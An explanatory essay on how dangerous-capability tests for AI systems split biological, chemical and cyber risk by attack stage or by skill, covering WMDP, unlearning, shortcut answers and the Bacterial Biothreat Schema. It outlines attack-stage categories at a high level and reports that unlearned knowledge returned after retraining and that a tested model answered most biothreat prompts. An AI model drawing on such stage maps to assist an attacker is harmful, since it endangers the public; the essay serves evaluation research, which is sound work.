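# Splitting harmful capability into tests by attack stage or by cognitive skill

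## Two ways to divide a harmful capability

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help a person cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They ultimately want to know whether someone with the system would get further towards causing that harm than they would without it. They almost never test this directly. Instead, they break the question into smaller tests, score an AI system on each, and infer the risk from the scores. How they divide the question greatly affects what the scores can show. Evaluators can divide the work by stage of attack, from the first plan to the release of a weapon, or by the kind of skill it requires.

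Testing the whole capability would mean having volunteers build a weapon, which would be dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, researchers who run or publish a study of AI assistance in weapons development may unintentionally violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Their results may also be an "information hazard", meaning information that does harm when shared. The legal risk is greatest for studies of uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with existing resources such as web search. Researchers therefore often use similar but harmless tasks, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria.

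According to the same survey, comprehensive studies of weapons development are rare and expensive, and earlier uplift studies quickly went out of date as the models improved. A set of automatically marked questions is much cheaper to rerun on each new model.

Small tests can also be reused. Bryce Cai works on biology tests at SecureBio, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do in areas relevant to biosecurity. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai explains that evaluators aim for each test to measure one specific capability, so that several together cover one route of attack. If a different route later becomes the main worry, evaluators can combine the same tests in another way.

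Evaluators who test the parts separately must then infer how much a system would help with the whole. A system may pass every part and still be of little help, because somebody has to join the parts together and do the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory from start to finish. Separate tests may also understate the risk, because an attacker might combine several AI tools that evaluators have only tested one at a time. The international survey concludes that it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

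### The stage axis and the skill axis

An attack pathway is the sequence or network of steps from forming an intention to causing the harm. The stage axis divides a harmful capability by where each step falls in that pathway. For a biological attack, a coarse division would be planning, acquiring materials, production and release. Similarly, someone judging whether a caterer could provide dinner for a hundred guests could look separately at choosing the menu, buying the food, cooking it and serving it.

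The skill axis divides the same capability by the kind of competence each step requires. For the caterer, this means assessing separately whether she knows the safe temperature for cooked chicken, can work out why a sauce has split, can draw up a timetable for two ovens, and can actually cook. The same ability may be needed at different stages of the dinner. She needs to solve problems when a sauce splits, and also a day earlier, when the supplier delivers half the order.

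Both divisions are useful to people who have to act on the results. A weakness or strength at a particular stage points to a particular defence. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA targets the acquisition stage, so a system that helps mainly with acquisition challenges that defence and not others. Developers' own danger thresholds, however, tend to follow the kind of help a system gives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry consortium, describes an emerging consensus that a model crosses a critical line when its specialised knowledge, troubleshooting guidance or procedural instruction meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skill actors would need. This description is close to a list of skills and doesn't mention attack stages.

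### Four skills, and tacit knowledge

Four skills cover most of what evaluators test. Factual recall means answering a question with a correct fact, as in a multiple-choice test. Troubleshooting means finding why a procedure failed and what to change, given a description or image of the result. For example, a student whose yeast culture has not grown might have to decide whether the fault lies in the temperature, the growth medium or the yeast itself. Planning means choosing and ordering the steps, materials and people needed to reach a goal. Agentic execution means carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a code interpreter or a laboratory robot, rather than describing it.

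The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts developing plans and executing them under a single heading, "agentic capabilities", when it discusses how people might lose control of AI systems. For misuse, there is good reason to separate the two, because a system can write a sound plan for work it could not do itself, and that plan may be all that a capable person lacks. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of biological tests similarly distinguishes having the knowledge for a step from carrying it out independently.

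The four skills also overlap, and one test can draw on several. Troubleshooting a yeast culture requires recalling some facts about yeast, and an AI agent that runs a long task has to recall, plan and troubleshoot. If the agent does not finish, evaluators cannot tell from the score alone whether it lacked a fact, chose a poor order of steps or misused a tool. A success is more informative, since the agent must have had enough of each skill for that task.

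Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is rarely written down and is usually learned by doing or from colleagues. It is better treated as a property of some know-how than as a fifth skill, because troubleshooting, planning and especially hands-on work all involve it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, gives two examples: aseptic technique, which keeps unwanted microbes out of a sample, and judging the health of cells by sight.

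Researchers disagree about how well AI systems can supply such know-how. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) names specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, and suggests that language models may be materially lowering that barrier. Its evidence is large gains by novices, but on tasks that people do at a computer. The paper on the laboratory trial is more doubtful, and cautions that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much the models help with physical experiments, and that demonstration may convey tacit knowledge better than text does. Participants in that trial, both with and without access to AI models, rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model.

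The two findings are compatible. Before a written question can test tacit knowledge, an expert must put that knowledge into words. The part experts can put into words is presumably also the part a text-based system is most likely to be able to pass on. A high score on such questions is therefore decent evidence about that part of the know-how, but weak evidence about the rest, such as a steady hand or a practised eye.

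### The same contrast in schools and in the Navy

Test designers were classifying questions by both subject matter and kind of thinking long before anyone tested an AI system. One example is TIMSS, an international study that has assessed pupils in mathematics and science every four years since 1995. In *TIMSS 2023 Mathematics Framework*, Philpot, Lindquist and colleagues divide the mathematics assessment both by content and by the thinking pupils must do. At eighth grade, the score points are 30 percent number, 30 percent algebra, 20 percent geometry and measurement, and 20 percent data and probability. The same points are also divided into 35 percent knowing, 40 percent applying and 25 percent reasoning. An algebra question can fall under any of these three kinds of thinking.

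These targets apply to each dimension separately, so the percentages for algebra and for reasoning do not determine what share of the points goes to questions that require reasoning about algebra. If the designers spread reasoning evenly over the content, that share would be 7.5 percent (30 percent of 25 percent), but they could meet both targets with a much larger or smaller one.

Task analysis, the study of what a job consists of, has a similar contrast, and its version is closer to the problem of attack pathways because its content dimension is a sequence of steps. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) wrote *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* to help US Navy staff who design training courses. They argued that older methods catalogued the visible procedures of a job well but often missed the judgement involved, so the training missed it too. Their method starts with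 an interview in which an expert, such as a fire commander, breaks a task into three to six steps and identifies which ones require cognitive skill. A further interview explores that expertise through prompts about diagnosis, perception, improvisation, tricks of the trade and making up for the limits of equipment, much of which would count as tacit knowledge.

Militello and colleagues attach skills to particular steps, whereas the TIMSS designers set a total for each dimension. For an attack pathway, knowing which steps need which skills is more useful, because a system's skill at troubleshooting only matters at the steps where something is likely to go wrong.

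### Where an axis can enter a test

An evaluator can apply either axis when choosing a test's content, when deciding what the test-taker has to produce, and when grouping the scores for reporting. These decisions are independent, so it helps to check each one separately for any given test.

A test's topics and its answer format can be chosen separately. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), for example, draws on the stages of an attack for its biology content, but all its questions are multiple choice. A high score is mostly evidence that the system can pick out correct statements about those stages, though a reader who saw only the list of topics might take it as evidence of competence at every stage.

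The answer format does not determine which skill a question tests either, although it limits the possibilities. Fives and DiDonato-Barnes (2013), in *Classroom Test Construction*, warn teachers that people frequently confuse the type of question with the type of thinking it demands. A multiple-choice question can require analysis, and an essay on four causes of the American Civil War can require only recall if the pupils memorised a list of them. Similarly, if a model's training data included a troubleshooting problem and its solution, the model may answer from memory, in which case the question tests recall instead of diagnosis. Multiple-choice questions, however good, cannot show that a system can carry out a long task with tools, because they only require it to choose an answer.

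One test from industry illustrates all three decisions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a question set that the company made with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Its content follows both axes, with questions that span five stages of creating a biological threat and come in two kinds. To answer the "tacit knowledge" questions, a person would have to know people in the field or track down paper authors. Only people who have tried the procedure know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. OpenAI's use of "tacit" thus refers partly to personal contacts, and its troubleshooting questions are closer to the hands-on meaning of the term. All the questions are multiple choice, and OpenAI has never published them, so a model is less likely to answer from memory.

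OpenAI compares each model's overall score with two human baselines, which are the scores of people with stated expertise on the same test. As of August 2025, every model the company had tested had beaten 63 percent, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, but none had beaten the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. Both comparisons are useful, but the test covers both attack stages and cognitive skills, and the overall score doesn't separate results by either. A model that falls short of 80 percent could be slightly weak everywhere or very weak at a single stage, and its overall score would be the same.

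### What averages can conceal

Reporting an average for each stage and an average for each skill helps, but it can still fail completely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a pathway has three stages, A, B and C, and evaluators test recall (R), troubleshooting (T) and execution (E) at each stage, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose also that stage A requires only recall and troubleshooting, stage B only recall and execution, and stage C only troubleshooting and execution.

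| Stage (skills it needs) | Model 1: R | Model 1: T | Model 1: E | Model 1: stage average | Model 2: R | Model 2: T | Model 2: E | Model 2: stage average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (R and T) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B (R and E) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C (T and E) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Skill average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | |

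Both models score two thirds on every stage and two thirds on every skill, so averaging by stage or by skill shows no difference between them. Model 1 still completes the whole pathway, because at each stage it fails only on a skill that the stage does not need. Model 2 completes none of the stages, because it cannot troubleshoot at A, lacks the facts at B and cannot do the work at C.

With three stages and three skills, exactly six patterns of passes and failures give an average of two thirds for every stage and every skill. The model completes the whole pathway in one of these patterns, a single stage in three, and no stage in two. The averages can't determine the grid because it contains nine results, and the six averages provide only five independent numbers, since the stage averages and the skill averages must add up to the same total.

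The example assumes that the model works alone. A person who uses Model 2 and can troubleshoot at stage A gets through that stage, so a gap in the grid protects only against people who cannot fill it themselves. Evaluators who worry about novices could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same grid than those who worry about trained biologists.

Evaluators could report every combination of stage and skill, but each figure would then rest on few questions. For the TIMSS school tests, *Content and Cognitive Domains (Grade 8)* presents results by content and by kind of thinking, but describes these part-scores as somewhat less robust than the overall result because they are based on fewer questions. If a model gets two thirds of the answers right on a test of 90 questions, spread evenly over the nine combinations, the standard error, a common measure of how much a score varies by chance,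 is about 5 percentage points for the whole test, 9 points for one stage or one skill, and 15 points for one combination.

Knowing which skills each stage needs would ease the problem. In the example, three of the nine combinations are irrelevant. An evaluator who dropped them could put fifteen questions into each of the other six, lowering the standard error for each to about 12 points. But the list of skills has to be right. A fire commander can list the skills needed to command a crew at a fire. For a biological attack, there are few people to interview, and governments classify much of the relevant data.

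## WMDP, a multiple-choice test built on attack stages

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its designers chose the topics in all three subjects by stage of attack.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test intended to measure how much hazardous knowledge a language model has. It was also meant to help researchers check "unlearning", which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. At the time, organisations that tested for dangerous capabilities mostly kept their tests private, and each test covered only a few specific routes of attack. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 developing their questions and then released them publicly.

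### From threat models to questions

The question writers were academics and technical consultants. They first wrote threat models, which describe how an attacker would proceed and where a language model might help. They used these to work out what the attacker would need to know along the way, and wrote questions about it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

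The threat model for biology begins with ideation, meaning actively planning an attack. Next is a design-build-test-learn loop, in which someone obtains a blueprint, makes the agent, measures its properties and revises the design. The final stage is release. Li and colleagues aimed to cover each stage with areas of biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

| Stage | Topics in the test |
|---|---|
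| Ideation | Past biological weapons and attacks; research on enhanced pathogens; viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells) |
| Design | None named |
| Build | Methods for reconstructing viruses; knowledge that could widen access to pathogens |
| Test and learn | Laboratory measurements of viruses |
| Release | Some of the questions on past weapons and attacks |

The cybersecurity questions follow four stages of an attack: reconnaissance (gathering information about a target), weaponisation (finding a weakness and writing code that takes advantage of it), exploitation (using that code to get in) and post-exploitation (keeping control of the machine without anyone noticing). The chemistry categories include general knowledge, sourcing materials, synthesis, purification, checking the product, deployment and avoiding detection.

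The published version of the test has 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry). Another version of the paper lists 4,157 (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry), so comparing scores requires knowing which set each evaluator used.

### The same answer format at every stage

Every question has four possible answers, and the model has to choose one. In the standard procedure, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable letter as its answer, so the model doesn't write a reply. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

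A multiple-choice question about purifying a chemical doesn't test whether a model could plan the work or fix a batch that had gone wrong. Li and colleagues say their biology questions include some tacit knowledge, such as what's needed to troubleshoot experiments, but picking the right diagnosis from a list of four is easier than producing it unprompted. They also acknowledge that models may answer from memory, since many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the training data.

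But some of the multiple-choice questions test more than factual recall. Many of the weaponisation questions require a model to interpret computer code or a record of network traffic, whereas the exploitation and post-exploitation questions involve well-known hacking tools. The skill tested therefore changes with the stage. If a model does badly on weaponisation, its score can't show whether it lacks knowledge of that stage or is poor at reading code.

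Comparisons between subjects have the same weakness. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82.2 percent on biology, 64.7 percent on chemistry and 55.3 percent on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity score may be lower than the biology score because GPT-4 had less information about cyberattacks than about biological ones, or because it was worse at analysing code than at recalling facts.

Developers who report WMDP scores tend to describe the test by the skill it measures, using labels that fit its multiple-choice format well. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) calls it a measure of "hazardous-knowledge recall". The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses the model CWM, uses "dual-use conceptual knowledge", and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* uses "dual-use knowledge".

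### Stages with few questions

Because the test gives every question equal weight, a stage with few questions barely affects the score. In the cybersecurity part, 1,242 of the 1,987 questions (about 63 percent) are about weaponisation, and only 20 (1 percent) are about reconnaissance. A model that got every reconnaissance question wrong would score one percentage point lower than an otherwise identical model that got them all right. A separate reconnaissance score would not help much either, because the standard error on 20 questions is about 11 percentage points for a model that gets about half the answers right.

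Li and colleagues concentrated the questions on weaponisation because it is often the hardest part of a cyberattack and can take years, but once someone has packaged the resulting code, much less skilled people can use it. This is a defensible judgement about where help would matter most, but it means the overall score mostly reflects that one stage.

Li and colleagues left some of the gaps in biology for safety. A public question with a marked answer reveals a fact, so they added nothing on the release of pandemic pathogens beyond what the questions on past weapons already contained. They also left out some areas of dual-use biology. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content.

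WMDP tests knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous knowledge, resembles it or forms a component of it, but not that knowledge itself. A test of safe-breaking built the same way might include questions about how locks work, but none about how to open a particular safe.

Leaving out the questions that experts thought would help an attacker most was a responsible choice for a public test, but it means the test covers the less dangerous part of each stage. Evaluators also can't calculate a separate score for the release stage from the published categories, because the relevant questions are mixed with others about history.

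Li and colleagues offer some evidence that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for more sensitive ones, at least on the topics in a private set of biology questions. When they removed a model's knowledge of the WMDP topics, it also lost knowledge covered by the private set. This doesn't show that a model's score on well-covered stages predicts what it knows about a stage with almost no questions.

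Another objection is that an attacker's main obstacle may be getting materials and equipment rather than knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourcing may weaken this obstacle, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it, and that knowledge of more dangerous threats increases the expected harm even if the obstacle remains. The point about getting around the obstacle is a good reason to test knowledge about acquisition in particular. The closest category, on widening access to pathogens, has 135 questions, about a tenth of the biology part.

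### What a low score shows

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They add that a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

The claim about low scores is plausible for a model that answers from memory and to the best of its ability. A model that refuses to answer would also score low, even if it could have answered correctly, but this seems to be a minor problem in practice. In the tests for the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6 percent of the biology questions and 1.7 percent of the chemistry questions, and the other three models refused none.

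Unlearning poses a more serious difficulty. Li and colleagues developed a method that retrains a few layers of a model to disrupt its internal activity on hazardous text while keeping its activity on ordinary text close to the original. On Yi-34B, an openly available model, this cut the biology score from 75.3 to 30.7 percent, while a general knowledge score fell only from 72.6 to 70.6. The knowledge also seemed to be gone from inside the model, since simple classifiers trained to read the answers from its internal activity did only slightly better than chance.

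However, when Li and colleagues applied the method to another model and then trained it further on cybersecurity text, its cybersecurity score recovered. The model may have learned some of this anew, since the text covered the relevant topics, but an attacker would not care about the difference. If anyone can download and retrain a model, a low score applies only to the version that the evaluators tested. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cautions that lower scores after unlearning do not show that a model has completely or robustly lost a hazardous capability.

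A model that can search the web may not need to have learned what WMDP tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small language models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data did markedly worse on WMDP's biology questions. The researchers then used another AI model to write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered-data models did well on these questions when given the relevant abstract.

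The models' task was easier than a real search. They received the right passage instead of having to find it, and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial. An attacker's question might require several papers that disagree with one another. Even so, the result shows that a model that lacks a fact can still use it well once a search tool supplies it.

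WMDP is particularly exposed to this problem because its designers chose less sensitive material. They say that a low-skilled person can readily find most of the knowledge in the "build" questions online. A model's low score when answering from memory is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't supply the same facts with web access.

O'Brien and colleagues counter that if a search tool can find the information, people could use the tool themselves, so the model would probably provide little uplift. This is convincing for facts that are easy to find and understand, but less so when someone needs expertise to know what to search for or which paper to trust, since a model might provide that help. Evaluators who want to rule out such help would have to test the model with its search tool switched on.

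### High scores and shortcuts

Li and colleagues' caution about high scores is better supported. Their questions are separate, so a model never has to use one answer to work out the next, and critics have objected that sets of unconnected questions don't test the links between steps. The questions also don't test whether a model would give its knowledge to a user in a helpful and timely way. Developers have adopted the same caution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives the Beam model's results on the chemistry questions, states that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability.

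A high score may not even show that a model knows the facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer to each biology question scores 46 percent, nearly twice the rate of random guessing. Suppose, for example, that the question is why dough rises, and the options are "salt feeds the yeast", "the flour melts", "water turns to oil" and "yeast ferments sugar and releases carbon dioxide, which the dough traps". Someone who had never baked could guess the last answer because it is the longest and most detailed.

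The researchers also gave three language models the four answer choices without the question. The models scored 54.67, 51.38 and 50.12 percent. One of them, Llama 3.3, reportedly has a knowledge cutoff several months before WMDP's release, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain its result.

All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or about 32 percent. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180. The clues must therefore be concentrated in certain questions and usable by different models. O'Brien and colleagues set those 405 questions aside and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

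The 405 shortcut questions still seem to test some knowledge. In the baking example, someone who couldn't see the question might pick the right answer because it is the only true statement on the list, but recognising it takes some knowledge of baking. The researchers' results suggest that this happens in WMDP too. Their unfiltered model scored 73 percent on the shortcut questions and 43 percent on the robust ones, while a model trained on more lightly filtered data scored 57 and 34 percent. Removing biology text lowered the score more on the shortcut questions than on the robust ones. If the models had relied only on the length or style of the answers, removing that text should have made little difference to the shortcut scores.

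Shortcuts matter more when a model's score is low. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of the questions from knowledge and guesses the rest with success rate *g*. Its score is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which gives *k* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). The unfiltered model scored about 53 percent on the full set. If it guessed at random (*g* = 0.25), it answered about 37 percent of the questions from knowledge. If it guessed as well as someone who always picks the longest option (*g* = 0.46), the share was only about 13 percent. For a score of 86 percent, the same two assumptions give 81 and 74 percent.

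Shortcuts therefore make middling scores very hard to interpret but matter less for high ones. The higher guessing rate is probably too pessimistic for weak models, since the lightly filtered model scored only 41 percent on the full set, less than it would have scored by always choosing the longest answer.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by changing the format. O'Brien and colleagues also tested 1,076 of the questions without listing the answers together, so the model couldn't compare them. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, corrected for length. The filtered models scored close to chance on this version.

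### Scores in 2025 and 2026

On the original biology questions, scores have changed little since 2024, when GPT-4 reached 82.2 percent. Amazon's Nova Premier scored 84 percent in 2025, just 2 points more than the less capable Nova Pro. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives results for four models, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Model | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) |
|---|---|---|
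| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 |
| CWM | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 |

The biology part is saturated or nearly saturated, since the two best models are a tenth of a point apart. There are stronger models in 2026, but they can score at most 14 points higher. Some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous or wrongly marked questions, which better models would not fix.

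The chemistry part still shows some differences between models. Llama 4 Maverick scores almost 12 points higher than GPT-4 did earlier and about 11 points higher than Qwen3-Coder. But this part has only 408 questions, so the margins of error are more than twice as wide as for biology, and the 3-point gap between the top two models could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues suggested that a score above some threshold could trigger a fuller evaluation, such as having biosecurity experts probe the model for dangerous abilities. Saturation undermines this use. If nearly every capable model scores above 80 percent on biology, a threshold at that level would flag almost all of them and help little in deciding which to examine first. The test remains more useful for checking whether filtering or unlearning has worked, because researchers then look for large drops from a high starting score.

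## The Bacterial Biothreat Schema, a detailed map of stages

WMDP takes its topics from the stages of an attack but has hardly any questions on some of them. A later project tried to cover every stage. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bacterial Biothreat Schema, a structured list of what someone would have to do to develop and use a bacterial weapon. It is probably the most thorough published example of splitting harmful capability by attack stage. Two companion papers turn the schema into a test, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), and try it on a model.

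### Five levels, from categories to prompts

The framework has five levels. A category is a broad part of an attack, such as acquisition, and an element is a part of a category, such as obtaining equipment. A task is something the attacker would have to do. A query is a question the attacker might ask to learn how to do it, and a prompt is the text that evaluators send to a model, often with more detail about the situation. For a caterer, the category might be buying food, the element buying fish, and the task choosing a supplier. A query would be "How can I tell whether fish is fresh?", and a prompt might add the kind of fish, the number of guests and the day of the dinner.

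The researchers drafted the categories and elements from earlier literature and their own experience. Ten biosecurity experts, whose past and present employers include the FBI and several universities, criticised the draft and extended it to its final 9 categories and 27 elements. The same experts listed 117 tasks, following instructions to include only those specific to biological weapons and likely to remain necessary for at least five years. For each task they recorded whether it was essential or merely helpful, whether it applied to every kind of attack, whether it was technical, operational or both, and how much an AI model might help with it.

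Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote the queries. The non-experts, such as graduate students with little or no training in biology, were meant to ask what an attacker without expertise might ask. At least three people, including at least one expert, worked on each task, and five people worked on each task for which the experts expected extensive help from AI.

The group produced 2,991 queries, which the researchers cut to 1,361. They dropped queries that made no sense or that anyone could easily answer without AI, merged those with the same meaning, and removed those about terrorism in general. They also set aside some that were specific enough to serve as prompts.

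| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries | Queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a biological weapon | 3 | 15 | 181 | 12.1 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 | 13.0 |
| Choice of bacterium | 2 | 8 | 133 | 16.6 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 | 11.6 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 | 13.4 |
| Weaponisation | 3 | 10 | 113 | 11.3 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 | 11.4 |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 | 6.0 |
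| Operational security (avoiding discovery) | 3 | 13 | 95 | 7.3 |
| Total | 27 | 117 | 1,361 | 11.6 |

### Steps outside the laboratory

Production and weaponisation, the two categories closest to laboratory work, contain 381 of the queries. The remaining 980, about 72 percent, belong to other parts of an attack. A test of laboratory skill alone would therefore miss most of what the schema covers, including choosing a target, recruiting people, finding premises and avoiding the authorities.

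The 72 percent is a rough figure, because the categories don't separate biology from everything else. Choosing a bacterium requires biological knowledge, and some production tasks may be mostly logistical. The experts' labels of "technical" and "operational" would give a better estimate, but the published counts don't use them. A stricter count, limited to the three categories least related to laboratory work (deciding on a biological weapon, target selection and operational security), gives 367 queries, or 27 percent.

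Neither figure measures a share of the risk, because the number of queries in a category depends on how many tasks the experts named and how many people wrote queries for each. The counts show how much a laboratory test leaves out, but not how important the omitted material is. A single difficult production task might stop an attack, while an attacker could probably choose a target without help.

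### Ackerman and colleagues' objections to earlier tests

Ackerman and colleagues criticize earlier tests for neglecting steps that are not strictly biological, for using unconnected questions that fail to capture the parts of a threat or the links between them, and for not accounting for differences in attackers' abilities.

They illustrate the objection about unconnected questions with two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions. Model 1 gets 40 right and Model 2 gets 50, so Model 2 looks more dangerous. But if the questions fall into ten groups of ten, Model 1 might get four right in every group, while Model 2 gets everything right in five groups and nothing right in the other five. The totals don't show this difference, and once it is known, it's no longer obvious which model is the greater risk.

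This is a good argument for reporting part-scores, but not specifically for dividing a test by stage. The groups in the example stand for measures of risk, such as accuracy, novelty, potential damage and uplift. If they stood for stages, which model posed more risk would depend on which stages the attacker could complete without help. Model 1 would give a novice some help at every stage, whereas Model 2 would suit a skilled group that needed help only at the five stages it covers.

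The schema links each query to a task, an element and a category, so an evaluator can see which part of an attack a model's answer concerns. But experts rate each answer separately, so a high score doesn't show that the model could use the result of one step in the next.

### Why "schema" and not "chain"

Ackerman and colleagues chose the word "schema" over "biothreat chain", a term writers on biological weapons often use, because the experts' comments showed that the process is often not linear. It has feedback loops, such as when someone whose product fails a check has to go back and make it again, and alternative routes to the same result. Operational security matters throughout, so it isn't treated as a stage.

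Alternative routes make an average score harder to interpret. Suppose there are four ways to obtain something, and a model can fully explain one but gives no useful information about the other three. It would score 25 percent on that part of the test, yet an attacker who can use that route needs no other. The experts' labels could help because they record which tasks are essential and which apply only to some routes. However, the main results of the first B3 trial are percentages of all answers, so an optional task counts as much as an essential one.

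Outside researchers can check only part of the schema. Ackerman and colleagues say that spelling out the structure lets others criticise it, but they restrict the ordered list of tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint. The public version also gives no details for the last four categories, which contain 30 percent of the queries. These precautions are sensible, but they mean few people can tell whether a task is missing.

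As far as the researchers know, nobody involved in the schema has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so it rests on past cases and deduction. They acknowledge that an attacker might find an approach the experts did not think of, and therefore recommend combining the test with red teaming, in which people play the attacker and probe for weaknesses.

### Attackers with different abilities

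The same answer may greatly help a novice but be useless to a state weapons programme. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can act on information by pooling skills and equipment. States start from a high level, so their relative gain may be smaller, but even a modest gain could have a larger absolute effect when combined with specialist staff and advanced facilities. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users.

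B3 reflects such differences mainly in who wrote the questions. The non-experts supplied queries that a specialist might never think to ask, which is an advantage over a test written only by specialists. But the results of the first trial do not distinguish between attackers. Neither does the scale on which experts rated the danger of an answer, since one of its levels covers answers that would cause harm if shown to "experts or rank amateurs". An answer that only an expert could use could therefore get the same rating as one that would help almost anyone.

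*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that, before running a test, evaluators specify the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. A rating such as "sufficient detail" would then be easier to interpret, because raters would know who the detail had to be sufficient for. It would also mean more work. Even with only two levels for each of the six attributes, there would be 64 possible profiles, so evaluators would have to pick the few that worried them most.

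### From queries to a set of 1,010 prompts

In the second paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts and linked them to the schema. The prompts came from people writing them on a website, from red teaming and from existing tests. The red-teaming plan called for participants with different technical and operational abilities to play various attackers in simulated scenarios. The researchers then removed duplicates and poor-quality prompts, checked whether each remaining prompt could reveal uplift, and kept 1,010.

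The check for uplift used ordinary search tools without a language model. If someone could easily answer a prompt that way, a model's answer would add little, so the prompt was not worth including. This check is a clear improvement on WMDP, which had no such filter. It is still only indirect evidence of uplift, because nobody compared people who had the model with people who did not.

The researchers gave four reasons for including prompts: the information might not be on the web, the question needed analysis as well as searching, finding everything might take hours, or a search gave a wrong answer. These reasons are the closest the framework comes to splitting tests by cognitive skill, because they distinguish a model that saves time from one that works something out. They also weaken the project's claim that models cannot train on the answers because the answers are not online. If someone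 could find an answer online after hours of searching, a model could have learned from the same information.

### The first trial of the test

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave the prompts to one unnamed model and asked experts to rate its answers. The model had its usual safeguards but refused only 8.1 percent of the prompts. The researchers would expect a safe model to refuse most of them.

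The experts rated each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and danger, which the paper calls "safety" although a higher number means a more dangerous answer. They also rated how novel the answer was and how likely they would be to accept it instead of looking elsewhere. The researchers set two thresholds for concern, 6 for cautious users of the test and 8 for more tolerant ones.

| Rating | Average | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
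|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The difference between accuracy and completeness is the most informative result. Nearly two thirds of the answers scored 8 or more for accuracy, but only 13 percent included all the essential steps, which was required to score 8 for completeness. The model's answers were mostly accurate but usually left out something a person would need, and a multiple-choice test could not have revealed these omissions.

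The paper also combines the ratings into a risk score. As printed, its main part is

5*D* × (*A* × *C*)/2,

where *D* is danger, *A* accuracy and *C* completeness, with further adjustments for novelty, acceptance and refusals. An answer with top ratings would score 2,500, which does not fit the paper's thresholds of 55 and 70. The multiplication sign after 5*D* is probably a misprint for a plus sign. With addition the maximum is 100, and the average ratings give about 34.5 (17.15 + 17.39), close to the reported average of 32.8. The difference matters because, with addition, a perfectly accurate and complete answer still scores 50 when its danger rating is zero.

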